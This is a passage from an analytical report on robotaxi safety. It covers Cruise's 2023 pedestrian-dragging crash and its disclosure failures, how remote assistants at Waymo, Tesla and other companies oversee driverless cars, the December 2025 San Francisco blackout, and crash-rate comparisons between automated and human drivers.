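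Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to three city departments, which supports that conclusion. But the conclusion deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also notes that the firm's clients included General Motors, whose internal discussions the report leaves out. In addition, some Cruise employees recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

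It seems likely that Cruise's staff were prepared to answer questions but glad not to be asked any. They had an obvious motive to avoid questions, since the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices that morning to discuss expanding the fleet. The company's treatment of the press is harder to excuse, because it kept giving reporters a statement that senior members of its communications team knew was false.

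Cruise also kept its driverless cars on the road for about three more weeks. On the afternoon of 3 October, its engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people underneath them or beyond the area right next to them. Vogt, by then the chief executive, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", and Cruise later said it was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. That record suggests such crashes were rare, but the software still had the same flaw and could have dragged the next person who ended up under a car.

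### Suspension, recall and closure

DMV officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. By 16 October they were accusing Cruise of having misled them, and the business then unravelled quickly:

- On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Cruise could still test its cars with safety drivers, so the state had in effect put back the person Cruise had removed.
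- On 27 October Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in every city.
- On 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. It had written a software update that would have kept the car still after the October crash.
- On 19 November Vogt resigned.
- On 14 December Cruise announced that it was cutting 24% of its workforce. It also dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

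Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Nobody had taken charge of telling the authorities what had happened. Several employees briefed officials without having seen the full video, and the chief legal officer said he didn't know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting. More than 200 people joined the company's online "war room", and the leadership disbanded its crisis team within 24 hours of the crash.

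Cruise began returning cars to public roads in May 2024, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December. General Motors absorbed Cruise in February 2025 to work on technology for personal cars.

### Fines, losses and the price of concealment

The utilities commission had ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for withholding information and making misleading public comments. In January 2024 Cruise offered to settle the case for $75,000. An administrative law judge denied its request for mediation and told it to submit the proposed settlement for approval, with Quinn Emanuel's report attached. The Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NHTSA were also investigating.

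Cruise lost an average of about $6.2 million a day in the first quarter of 2023, so a $75,000 penalty equalled about 17 minutes of losses. General Motors had spent $3.45 billion on Cruise in March 2022 alone, including $2.1 billion for SoftBank's stake. Fines of this size could not have changed the company's decisions about safety drivers, but the power to suspend its permits could have, because without them Cruise had no driverless service to sell in its home city.

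Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, rather than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. The events of October partly support him. The DMV left Cruise's permits in place for three weeks after the crash and suspended them only after concluding that the company had misled it. Eleven of the employees who left Cruise had been involved in the briefings to regulators.

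Even if Cruise had been fully candid, it would probably have had to stop its driverless cars until it could fix them. One of the two grounds for the DMV's suspension order was that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise's chief legal officer said the DMV was mainly concerned that the car had failed to recognise a person underneath it. NHTSA's investigation, which opened on 16 October, covered three other incidents involving pedestrians. In August, the DMV had already asked Cruise to scale back its operations after a collision with a fire engine injured a passenger.

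Cruise filed its recall, with the software fix, a month after the crash. If the DMV had accepted the fix promptly, the crash alone would have cost Cruise roughly $190 million, which is a month of losses at its early-2023 rate, even if parking the cars saved nothing. Most of the further damage in 2023, including the loss of its leaders and its regulators' trust, probably came from concealment. It is harder to say whether concealment also caused the closure. General Motors stopped funding Cruise 14 months after the crash, and Cruise had been losing enormous sums before it. Concealment may have hastened a decision that the losses would eventually have forced.

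Safety drivers for all 950 cars would have cost $133 million a year, at the earlier estimate of $140,000 per car. Cruise was losing about that much every three weeks, so it could have afforded to keep safety drivers in a fleet of that size.

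## How much oversight do remote assistants provide?

Cruise's remote assistants did not connect to its car until it was already dragging a pedestrian. Every driverless-car company employs people in similar jobs, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. How much they can prevent depends on which decisions the software sends them and whether anyone is free to answer.

### From the car's question to its decision

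Suppose a Waymo car finds a lorry unloading in its lane. In his letter to Markey, Waymo's McNamara described a process that would go roughly like this:

1. The software sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently carry on alone, because a person might add useful context.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The software stays in control in the meantime. It often settles the question before the assistant replies.
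4. If it doesn't, the assistant answers, perhaps by suggesting a path around the lorry.
5. The software compares the path with what its sensors now detect, and then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to a shared pool. The next request may come from a different car in a different city.

In an example Waymo filmed, the software waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Other requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a car is clean or anyone is inside.

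The robotaxi company Motional told Markey that its software often sends a remote assistant a plan for approval. The assistant can accept the plan or propose another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6% as the software has got better at changing lanes, though Motional didn't disclose whether the total number of requests fell too.

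This help sometimes works as permission, although companies call all of it advice. May Mobility, another driverless-car company, has its assistants approve manoeuvres outside the software's pre-approved behaviour. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said that when one of its cars sends a request for confirmation at a dark traffic signal, it waits for an assistant to respond. An assistant can therefore keep a car where it is by withholding approval.

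Remote assistants can veto only the decisions that the software submits to them. A safety driver could also correct mistakes the software had not detected.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. According to the NTSB's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt.

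The software had correctly stopped the car, but the human answer reversed that decision. All seven companies that Markey questioned had assured him that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is fairly convincing when an assistant suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. It is much weaker when the software requests help because it cannot identify something, since it then cannot reliably recognise a wrong answer either.

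The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant made the mistake. A poor view of the bus or a careless reading of the question could explain it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection, but these explanations seem less likely because the assistant worked in Michigan and Waymo's connections to its American centres are fast.

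Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus, including one that followed the Waymo car, so people at the scene would not necessarily have done better. But an attentive, trained safety driver would probably have stayed put, since the car had already stopped and the bus was in plain view.

Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles the month before to update their software, after some of its cars had passed stopped school buses. The update may be why this car stopped in the first place, in which case a failure in another part of the system undid the benefit of the fix.

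Nobody outside the companies knows how common these mistakes are. Markey asked each company to list the crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional answered that it had none. May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, and so did Waymo, which replied five weeks after the Austin incident. Investigators could reconstruct the Austin case partly because the bus had its own cameras.

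Assistants have a clearer role after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo's response compares well with that of Cruise, whose staff apparently never called 911.

However, McNamara wrote that Waymo's software will pull over after a collision whether or not an assistant has confirmed it. On that description, Waymo does not require a person's approval before the car moves again, a rule that might have prevented the Cruise dragging. But the Santa Monica car stayed in its lane until an assistant guided it, so the software may respond differently to collisions with pedestrians.

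### Forty-three cars each, or 23, or 180

Waymo has 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the other half in Arizona and Michigan. The US half includes the entire Event Response Team, which handles collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 people are free for routine questions.

The ratio of cars to remote assistants depends heavily on which cars and which staff are counted. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles in an average hour. If they average 15 mph, about 1,590 of them are driving at any moment. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, whereas Waymo's own figure is for people on duty at one time. If 70 employees each worked 40 hours a week, a round-the-clock service would have only about 17 of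 them on duty at a time.

| What the ratio counts | Vehicles per assistant |
|---|---|
| Cars driving at an average moment, with 70 assistants on duty | 23 |
| All 3,000 cars, with 70 assistants on duty | 43 |
| All 3,000 cars, with 70 assistants on the payroll | 180 |

The work differs between companies too. WeRide's published ratio of 40 cars per assistant in China is close to Waymo's 43, but one cannot tell from it whether WeRide's staff watch the cars or wait for requests. According to Human Progress (2026), a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three cars and have since loosened the rule. A person with three cars could glance at each of them every few seconds, which is impossible with 40. Tesla's remote staff may also have to drive a car a short distance, and they cannot help anyone else while doing so.

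Human Progress argues that 70 people could cover 3,000 cars only if the software handled the vast majority of situations alone. That is true of driving time, because with 1,590 cars driving and one assistant per request, assistants can help at most about 4% of those cars at once. But the ratio is weak evidence of how often cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. Waymo's true rate could be far lower, but its staffing figure is also consistent with a request every few miles.

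### What seven companies told Markey

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. He asked how often the cars need help, where the staff work, what qualifications they have, how long signals take to travel between the cars and the staff, and how the companies protect the connection from hackers. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of its assistants work overseas.

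The table combines the companies' letters with later answers to Markey's staff. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds. A dash marks a figure that Markey's report does not include.

| Company | Where the assistants work | Typical delay | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 | 500 |
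| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 back | – |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | – |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad | – |
| Zoox | United States | – | 333 |

Markey's report calls the longer delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The concern seems overstated for assistants who only give advice. Using a Philippine centre instead of an American one adds about a fifth of a second to the round trip, while reading and answering the question takes several seconds. None of the seven published how long a car waits for an answer when responses are slowest, which would be more useful.

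Critics also objected to Waymo's use of foreign staff because they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive and retrains them every six months. Knowing local rules matters when an assistant answers a question about a school bus, but the one wrong answer that federal investigators have described in detail came from an assistant in Michigan.

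Working conditions vary between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than seven hours a day, excluding breaks, and get 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certification until they have retrained. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed an industry guide to good practice. An audit of training and procedures is useful, but it can't show whether there are enough staff for an emergency.

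All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Several gave reasons:

- Waymo called the rate a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the raw number is "not material", because the software resolves most requests before anyone answers.
- May Mobility wrote that companies count requests differently, so a comparison could mislead.
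- Nuro warned that detailed answers in a public letter could create security weaknesses.
- Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

The objections about counting have some merit, because a company whose software requests remote advice at every unusual junction might be safer than one whose software rarely does. But a regulator could solve this by defining the count, for example as answered requests per 1,000 miles. The commercial objection is harder to accept for a safety service on public streets, especially as Waymo already publishes detailed crash data.

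Markey's office concludes more broadly that frequent requests would undermine claims that the cars drive themselves. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, argues that Waymo admitted nothing shameful and that people should treat the partnership between humans and cars as normal. He is right that there is nothing wrong with needing help, and it is sensible for a car to request it before passing confusing roadworks. But the rate of requests still matters, because it determines how close the staff are to being overwhelmed.

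### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla gives its remote staff more control than the other six companies do. They can change a car's path or destination, reboot its systems and nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that staff can move a car stuck in a dangerous place without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

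Low-speed remote driving is a sensible way to move a stalled car. The speed limit also reduces the danger of a slow connection, because a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds at 10 mph, compared with 4 metres at 30 mph. However, Tesla did not disclose its connection delays or how often its staff take the controls. Markey's office found the lack of data on how often staff take over particularly worrying because Tesla's remote staff can drive the cars.

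Other companies consider the risks of remote driving greater than the benefit. Interiano wrote that a hacker could not remotely drive Aurora's trucks because they do not accept remote driving. McNamara rejected remote driving because it depends much more on a fast connection than remote assistance does. A company that forbids remote driving has to send someone to any car that its assistants cannot free with advice, which can take a long time if many cars are stuck at once.

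### When thousands of cars ask at once

A simple calculation shows how quickly that can happen:

Assistants busy on average = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

If 3,000 cars each request help twice an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, 50 assistants are busy on average. With 70 on duty and requests arriving at random, about one request in 200 has a short wait for a free assistant. These rates are assumptions, since Waymo does not disclose its own.

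| Requests per car per hour | Assistants busy or needed | Result with 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | Almost every request gets an immediate answer |
| 2.8 | 70 | No spare capacity |
| 6 | 150 | The queue grows until about 1,600 cars are waiting |

If each moving car sends six requests an hour, the fleet initially sends 300 a minute, and the assistants can answer 140. If each car stands still until it gets an answer, about 600 are waiting after five minutes. The queue keeps growing until only 1,400 cars are still moving, because together they send 140 requests a minute, as many as the assistants can answer. A typical wait is then about 11 minutes.

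A service that seems to have plenty of remote assistants on an ordinary day can still break down when demand triples. A large pool of assistants can easily absorb random variation in demand. Surges with a shared cause, such as a storm or a network failure, are much harder to absorb because many cars need help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting in congested streets.

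According to Waymo's later filing with the utilities commission, some signals were dark by noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help.

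The filing counts more than 1,500 stops, which some reports mistook for the number of stranded cars, though many cars stopped more than once. Waymo also points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

Those 829 cars were enough to strain a service built for the whole fleet. A car crossing a city whose traffic signals are out could easily reach ten of them in an hour. If all 829 cars had been driving at once and each had requested help ten times an hour, they would have kept 69 assistants busy, at 30 seconds per request. That is nearly all the assistants Waymo reported having on shift worldwide two months later, which would have left almost nobody for Phoenix or Los Angeles.

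### Blocked ambulances and unanswered calls

Waymo's hotline for emergency services also failed. City staff called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law that was due to take effect in July 2026 requires an answer within 30 seconds. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives.

San Francisco's county transportation authority reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation (SFCTA, 2026). A 40-minute delay could kill a patient, so a shortage of assistants can be dangerous even though they play no part in emergency braking.

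The SFMTA, the city's transport agency, identified 42 incidents and found that most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Waymo had let passengers finish their trips, and it still had to get the empty cars off the road. Bryant Walker Smith wrote in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Helping the cars one at a time may not clear such a jam, because the car at the front has to move first.

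Safety drivers would have prevented most of this, because any licensed driver can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without consulting anyone. Tesla's Bay Area cars, which have people at the wheel, completed all their rides that day, according to a company filing reported by Electrek.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports his view, since Waymo had about five hours between the first dark traffic signals and the surge in requests, when a manager could have called in staff or reduced the number of cars. The most valuable human oversight in this emergency would have been a decision about the whole fleet. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about broken signals, which should help someone make that decision sooner.

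Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff. Waymo's secrecy strengthens her case. The company at first withheld the number of stops from the utilities commission as confidential. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not give the ratio of assistants to cars in operation, or the number of extra staff it had hired for surges.

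One of Waymo's main remedies was to make its cars request confirmation from remote assistants less often. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars the context to cross dark intersections with fewer requests. The company said it had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution during its early deployment and was now "refining" it to match the size of its fleet.

Waymo reduced a human check because the check could not keep up with the company's growth. The decision was probably still right. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and a car stuck in an intersection is itself a danger. Saving money is an unlikely motive, because assistants add so little to the cost of a ride. But the same reasoning could justify removing checks that matter more, and outsiders can't judge each case without knowing how often an assistant's answer changes what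 the car does. Markey also asked for that figure, and no company provided it.

Both remedies could fail in a larger disaster. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an assistant can't help a car without a connection. Waymo's cars can look for a place to pull over when they lose contact, but an earthquake might leave few good places. Smart Cities Dive reports that the law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-author propose that regulators make companies rehearse such emergencies in simulations. Unlike a published ratio or an audit of procedures, a rehearsal would test the staffing directly.

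### Is this diluted oversight?

Stalled cars wait longer for help when each remote assistant covers too many cars, and hiring more assistants shortens the wait. For stalled cars, "diluted oversight" is therefore a largely accurate description of one person covering 43 cars: the safety driver's protection still exists in a weaker form, and more staff would restore it.

The phrase is misleading for sudden collisions. If Waymo hired an assistant for every car and changed nothing else, the pedestrian in the earlier braking example would be no safer, because each assistant would still be waiting for a request. Safety drivers had the authority to brake without being asked, and adding more assistants would not restore it.

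To replace a safety driver's protection remotely, a company would have to give its staff a working brake command and have them watch continuously. Waymo would again have to pay one worker per moving car, which means about 1,590 people on duty at an average moment rather than 70. They would have the same monotonous job as Uber's operator in Tempe, but with a narrower view of the road and a delay on the brakes, so they would probably provide less protection than a safety driver did.

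Senator Edward J. Markey is drafting a law on remote staff that would cover their location, signal delays, qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Better reporting could reveal before the next power cut that a fleet has too few assistants, but none of the four measures would enable an assistant to stop a moving car.

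## What does the crash record without safety drivers show?

Remote staff can't brake for a driverless car in time, so the harm it does depends mostly on how well its software drives. Waymo has published by far the largest record, covering 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It had earlier estimated a 92% reduction after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) estimated 94% after 220 million.

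### How Waymo arrives at 95%

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals use the standard Poisson method for rare events and treat the human rate as exact. The top row is based on only three crashes, but even the pessimistic end of its interval is a large reduction from the human rate.

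The human column is harder to get right. Waymo's researchers build it in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and traffic volumes for the areas where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A fleet's record resembles the single driver's, so one in 100 is the fair comparison.
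3. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because people crash more often on dense streets.
4. For the any-injury row only, they raise the human count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, on NHTSA's estimate, never reach the police.

For its own cars, Waymo counts crashes in which something touched the car, whoever was at fault, unless the car was legally parked.

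Waymo's own staff developed this method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. An earlier paper by the same group had found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but federal rules require it to report the crashes, and it publishes its mileage and case lists, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

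The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. They had only about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers would have had, 88 compared with 169, and these now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

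### What outsiders found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, which a human driver would never mention to the police. To make a fairer comparison with human drivers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They excluded about a quarter, mostly because the incident was not a crash, happened off public roads or involved manual driving. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of the remaining 736.

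Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The paper is still a preprint and relies on Waymo's mileage data, but it uses its own human benchmark and its own definition of a crash.

They could not do the same for any other company. No federal rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers a usable figure, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

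Insurance claims come closer than crash counts to measuring harm that the car caused, because people claim against a company when they think it owes them money. The reinsurer Swiss Re led two studies of Waymo's claims. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in the same zip codes and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The studies are not fully independent of Waymo, since three of the first study's six authors also wrote Waymo's own crash papers.

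### Is the human benchmark fair?

Streetsblog (2026) complained in a headline that human drivers set far too low a bar. The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and passengers expect a taxi driver to be safer than that. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not make a car "safe".

Waymo replies that its cars replace the average driver, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Swiss Re's second study uses a somewhat tougher benchmark, people driving recent cars, and still finds 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have had 29 such crashes over the distance Waymo drove, compared with Waymo's three.

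The choice of place matters. The table compares the two estimates of how many injury crashes human drivers are in per million miles.

| City | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo | Waymo's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |

Waymo's correction for unreported crashes multiplies the human rate by about 1.5, which accounts for the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, a further factor of 3.6 remains. Most of that probably comes from location, because the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems better in principle, but it means that the 90% reduction in injury crashes it claims for San Francisco depends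 heavily on one adjustment. The IIHS researchers found only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds there. In Austin, they found Waymo's rate slightly higher than the human one, based on two crashes.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, is 55% below the lower IIHS figure for human drivers, 1.49. This comparison is deliberately unfavourable to Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police, so the true reduction is very likely larger.

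A subtler problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an unreviewed preprint that covers every company reporting to NHTSA, used a language model to sort the descriptions by type and severity. In 46% of the crashes where the companies' forms named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the description did not mention the police. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification based on the description matched in only 7.

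That could make Waymo's crash reduction look too large in the IIHS study, which also relied on reading. The study found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes it classed as not reportable. If that share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes and all the crashes with police involvement belonged in the count, the reduction would shrink from 68% to about 44%. But the police were involved in only about 55% of the crashes the study did count, so some of those may not belong there. Police officers may also attend a minor collision because it involves a robotaxi.

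Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers, because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to be hurt. In one comparison, Jang found that somebody was injured in 28% of driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, and 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Occupancy accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. If every Waymo car carried a passenger and injuries rose in proportion, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 72%. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

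None of these corrections comes close to reversing the result. However, Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and its main cities have almost no snow. The record therefore supports a claim about Waymo's cars on the streets where they have driven, but it provides little evidence about their safety in a new climate or the safety of another company's software.

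### How many deaths, and what can they prove?

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in any company's automated-driving crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports one death in NHTSA's records of Waymo crashes from June 2025 to May 2026. In that crash, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where a passing driver ran over him and fled.

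Up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had probably been in between one and three fatal crashes on ordinary streets. One is a minimum because the two sources leave out the first five months of 2025. Three is a rough maximum because Waymo's category of serious crashes, which includes deaths, contains three crashes. A police report that Waymo had not yet obtained could raise that maximum.

According to Waymo's incident report, the Waymo car was struck and another car ran over the motorcyclist. The report is not a legal finding, and Waymo publishes no information on fault, which it calls a matter for the law.

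Small numbers like these support only weak conclusions. If a fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^−λn, which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. This is why the rule of thumb used earlier puts the upper limit on the death rate at about 3/n after n miles without a death. Each death increases the distance a company has to drive to show that its cars beat the national rate.

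| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 705 million |

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in the first row, but not without a death.

The national rate of 1.10 is hard to compare with Waymo's figures, however, because it counts people killed per mile of all traffic, while Waymo's figures count every fatal crash that one of its cars is in, including those that somebody else causes. The IIHS paper provides a better benchmark. Human drivers on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

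If Waymo's cars had the same rate of fatal crashes as human drivers, the chance of one fatal crash or none would be under 2%. The chance of two or fewer would be 6%, and of three or fewer 15%. Waymo's cars are therefore probably in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but a single fatal crash could decide whether the evidence passes the usual 5% test. The benchmark is also imperfect, since Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets. Waymo says that its cars have not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. It points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but the simulation covers only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, and software may cause other kinds.

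### Tesla, with monitors and without

Tesla's driverless cars had covered slightly more than 3.3 million miles by late October 2026. Even if nobody has died, the upper limit on their death rate is 91 per 100 million miles, or 83 times the national rate. This high limit is not evidence that the cars are dangerous. At the human rate for Waymo's cities, 3.3 million miles would produce 0.07 fatal crashes, so a record without deaths was almost certain even if the cars were no safer than human drivers.

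Minor crashes provide more evidence, although Tesla's earlier figures come from cars with safety monitors aboard. In January 2026 Electrek estimated that Tesla's Austin fleet had crashed about once every 55,000 miles. It compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for American drivers, which makes Tesla's crash rate look nine times as high. Electrek added that counting unreported crashes would bring the human rate closer to one per 200,000 miles.

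Both human figures seem to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. In 2022, about 10.5 million vehicles were involved in 5.9 million police-reported crashes, according to numbers Waymo cites to warn against this mistake. Counting vehicles raises the human rate to about one per 300,000 miles for reported crashes, or roughly one per 110,000 if Electrek's allowance for unreported crashes is right. Tesla's crash rate then appears to be between two and five and a half times the human rate.

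The local figures give an equally wide range. Tesla's 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles come to 17.5 per million miles, five times the rate of 3.48 that the IIHS researchers found for human drivers in Austin. But if only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a person to report, as in the IIHS sample, its rate would be about 3.8, close to the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla's service opened, so Tesla's count should include fewer trivial crashes. Tesla withholds its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't check how many of the crashes a person would have reported.

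On any of these readings, cars with an employee aboard to prevent crashes did no better than ordinary drivers, and possibly much worse. Tesla's driverless results since then look far better, with no injuries attributed to its cars in the first 3.1 million miles. Some of the contrast arises because Tesla counts an injury only when its car made the first contact, while Waymo counts injuries regardless of fault. In the IIHS sample, the Waymo car was the striking vehicle in 11 of 64 crashes, so a rule like Tesla's would have excluded most of Waymo's record as well.

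### Dangerous driving that never becomes a crash

Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports critics' claim that Waymo's data are incomplete. Crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, and the clearest example is a car passing a stopped school bus while children are crossing. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had done this, and one did it again in Austin the next month after a remote assistant's mistake.

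Human drivers pass school buses too, as several did in Austin, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a flaw in one car is present in thousands. A recall can correct them all at once, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do, but somebody has to notice the problem first. This flaw would not have shown up in the injury rate until a car hit a child.

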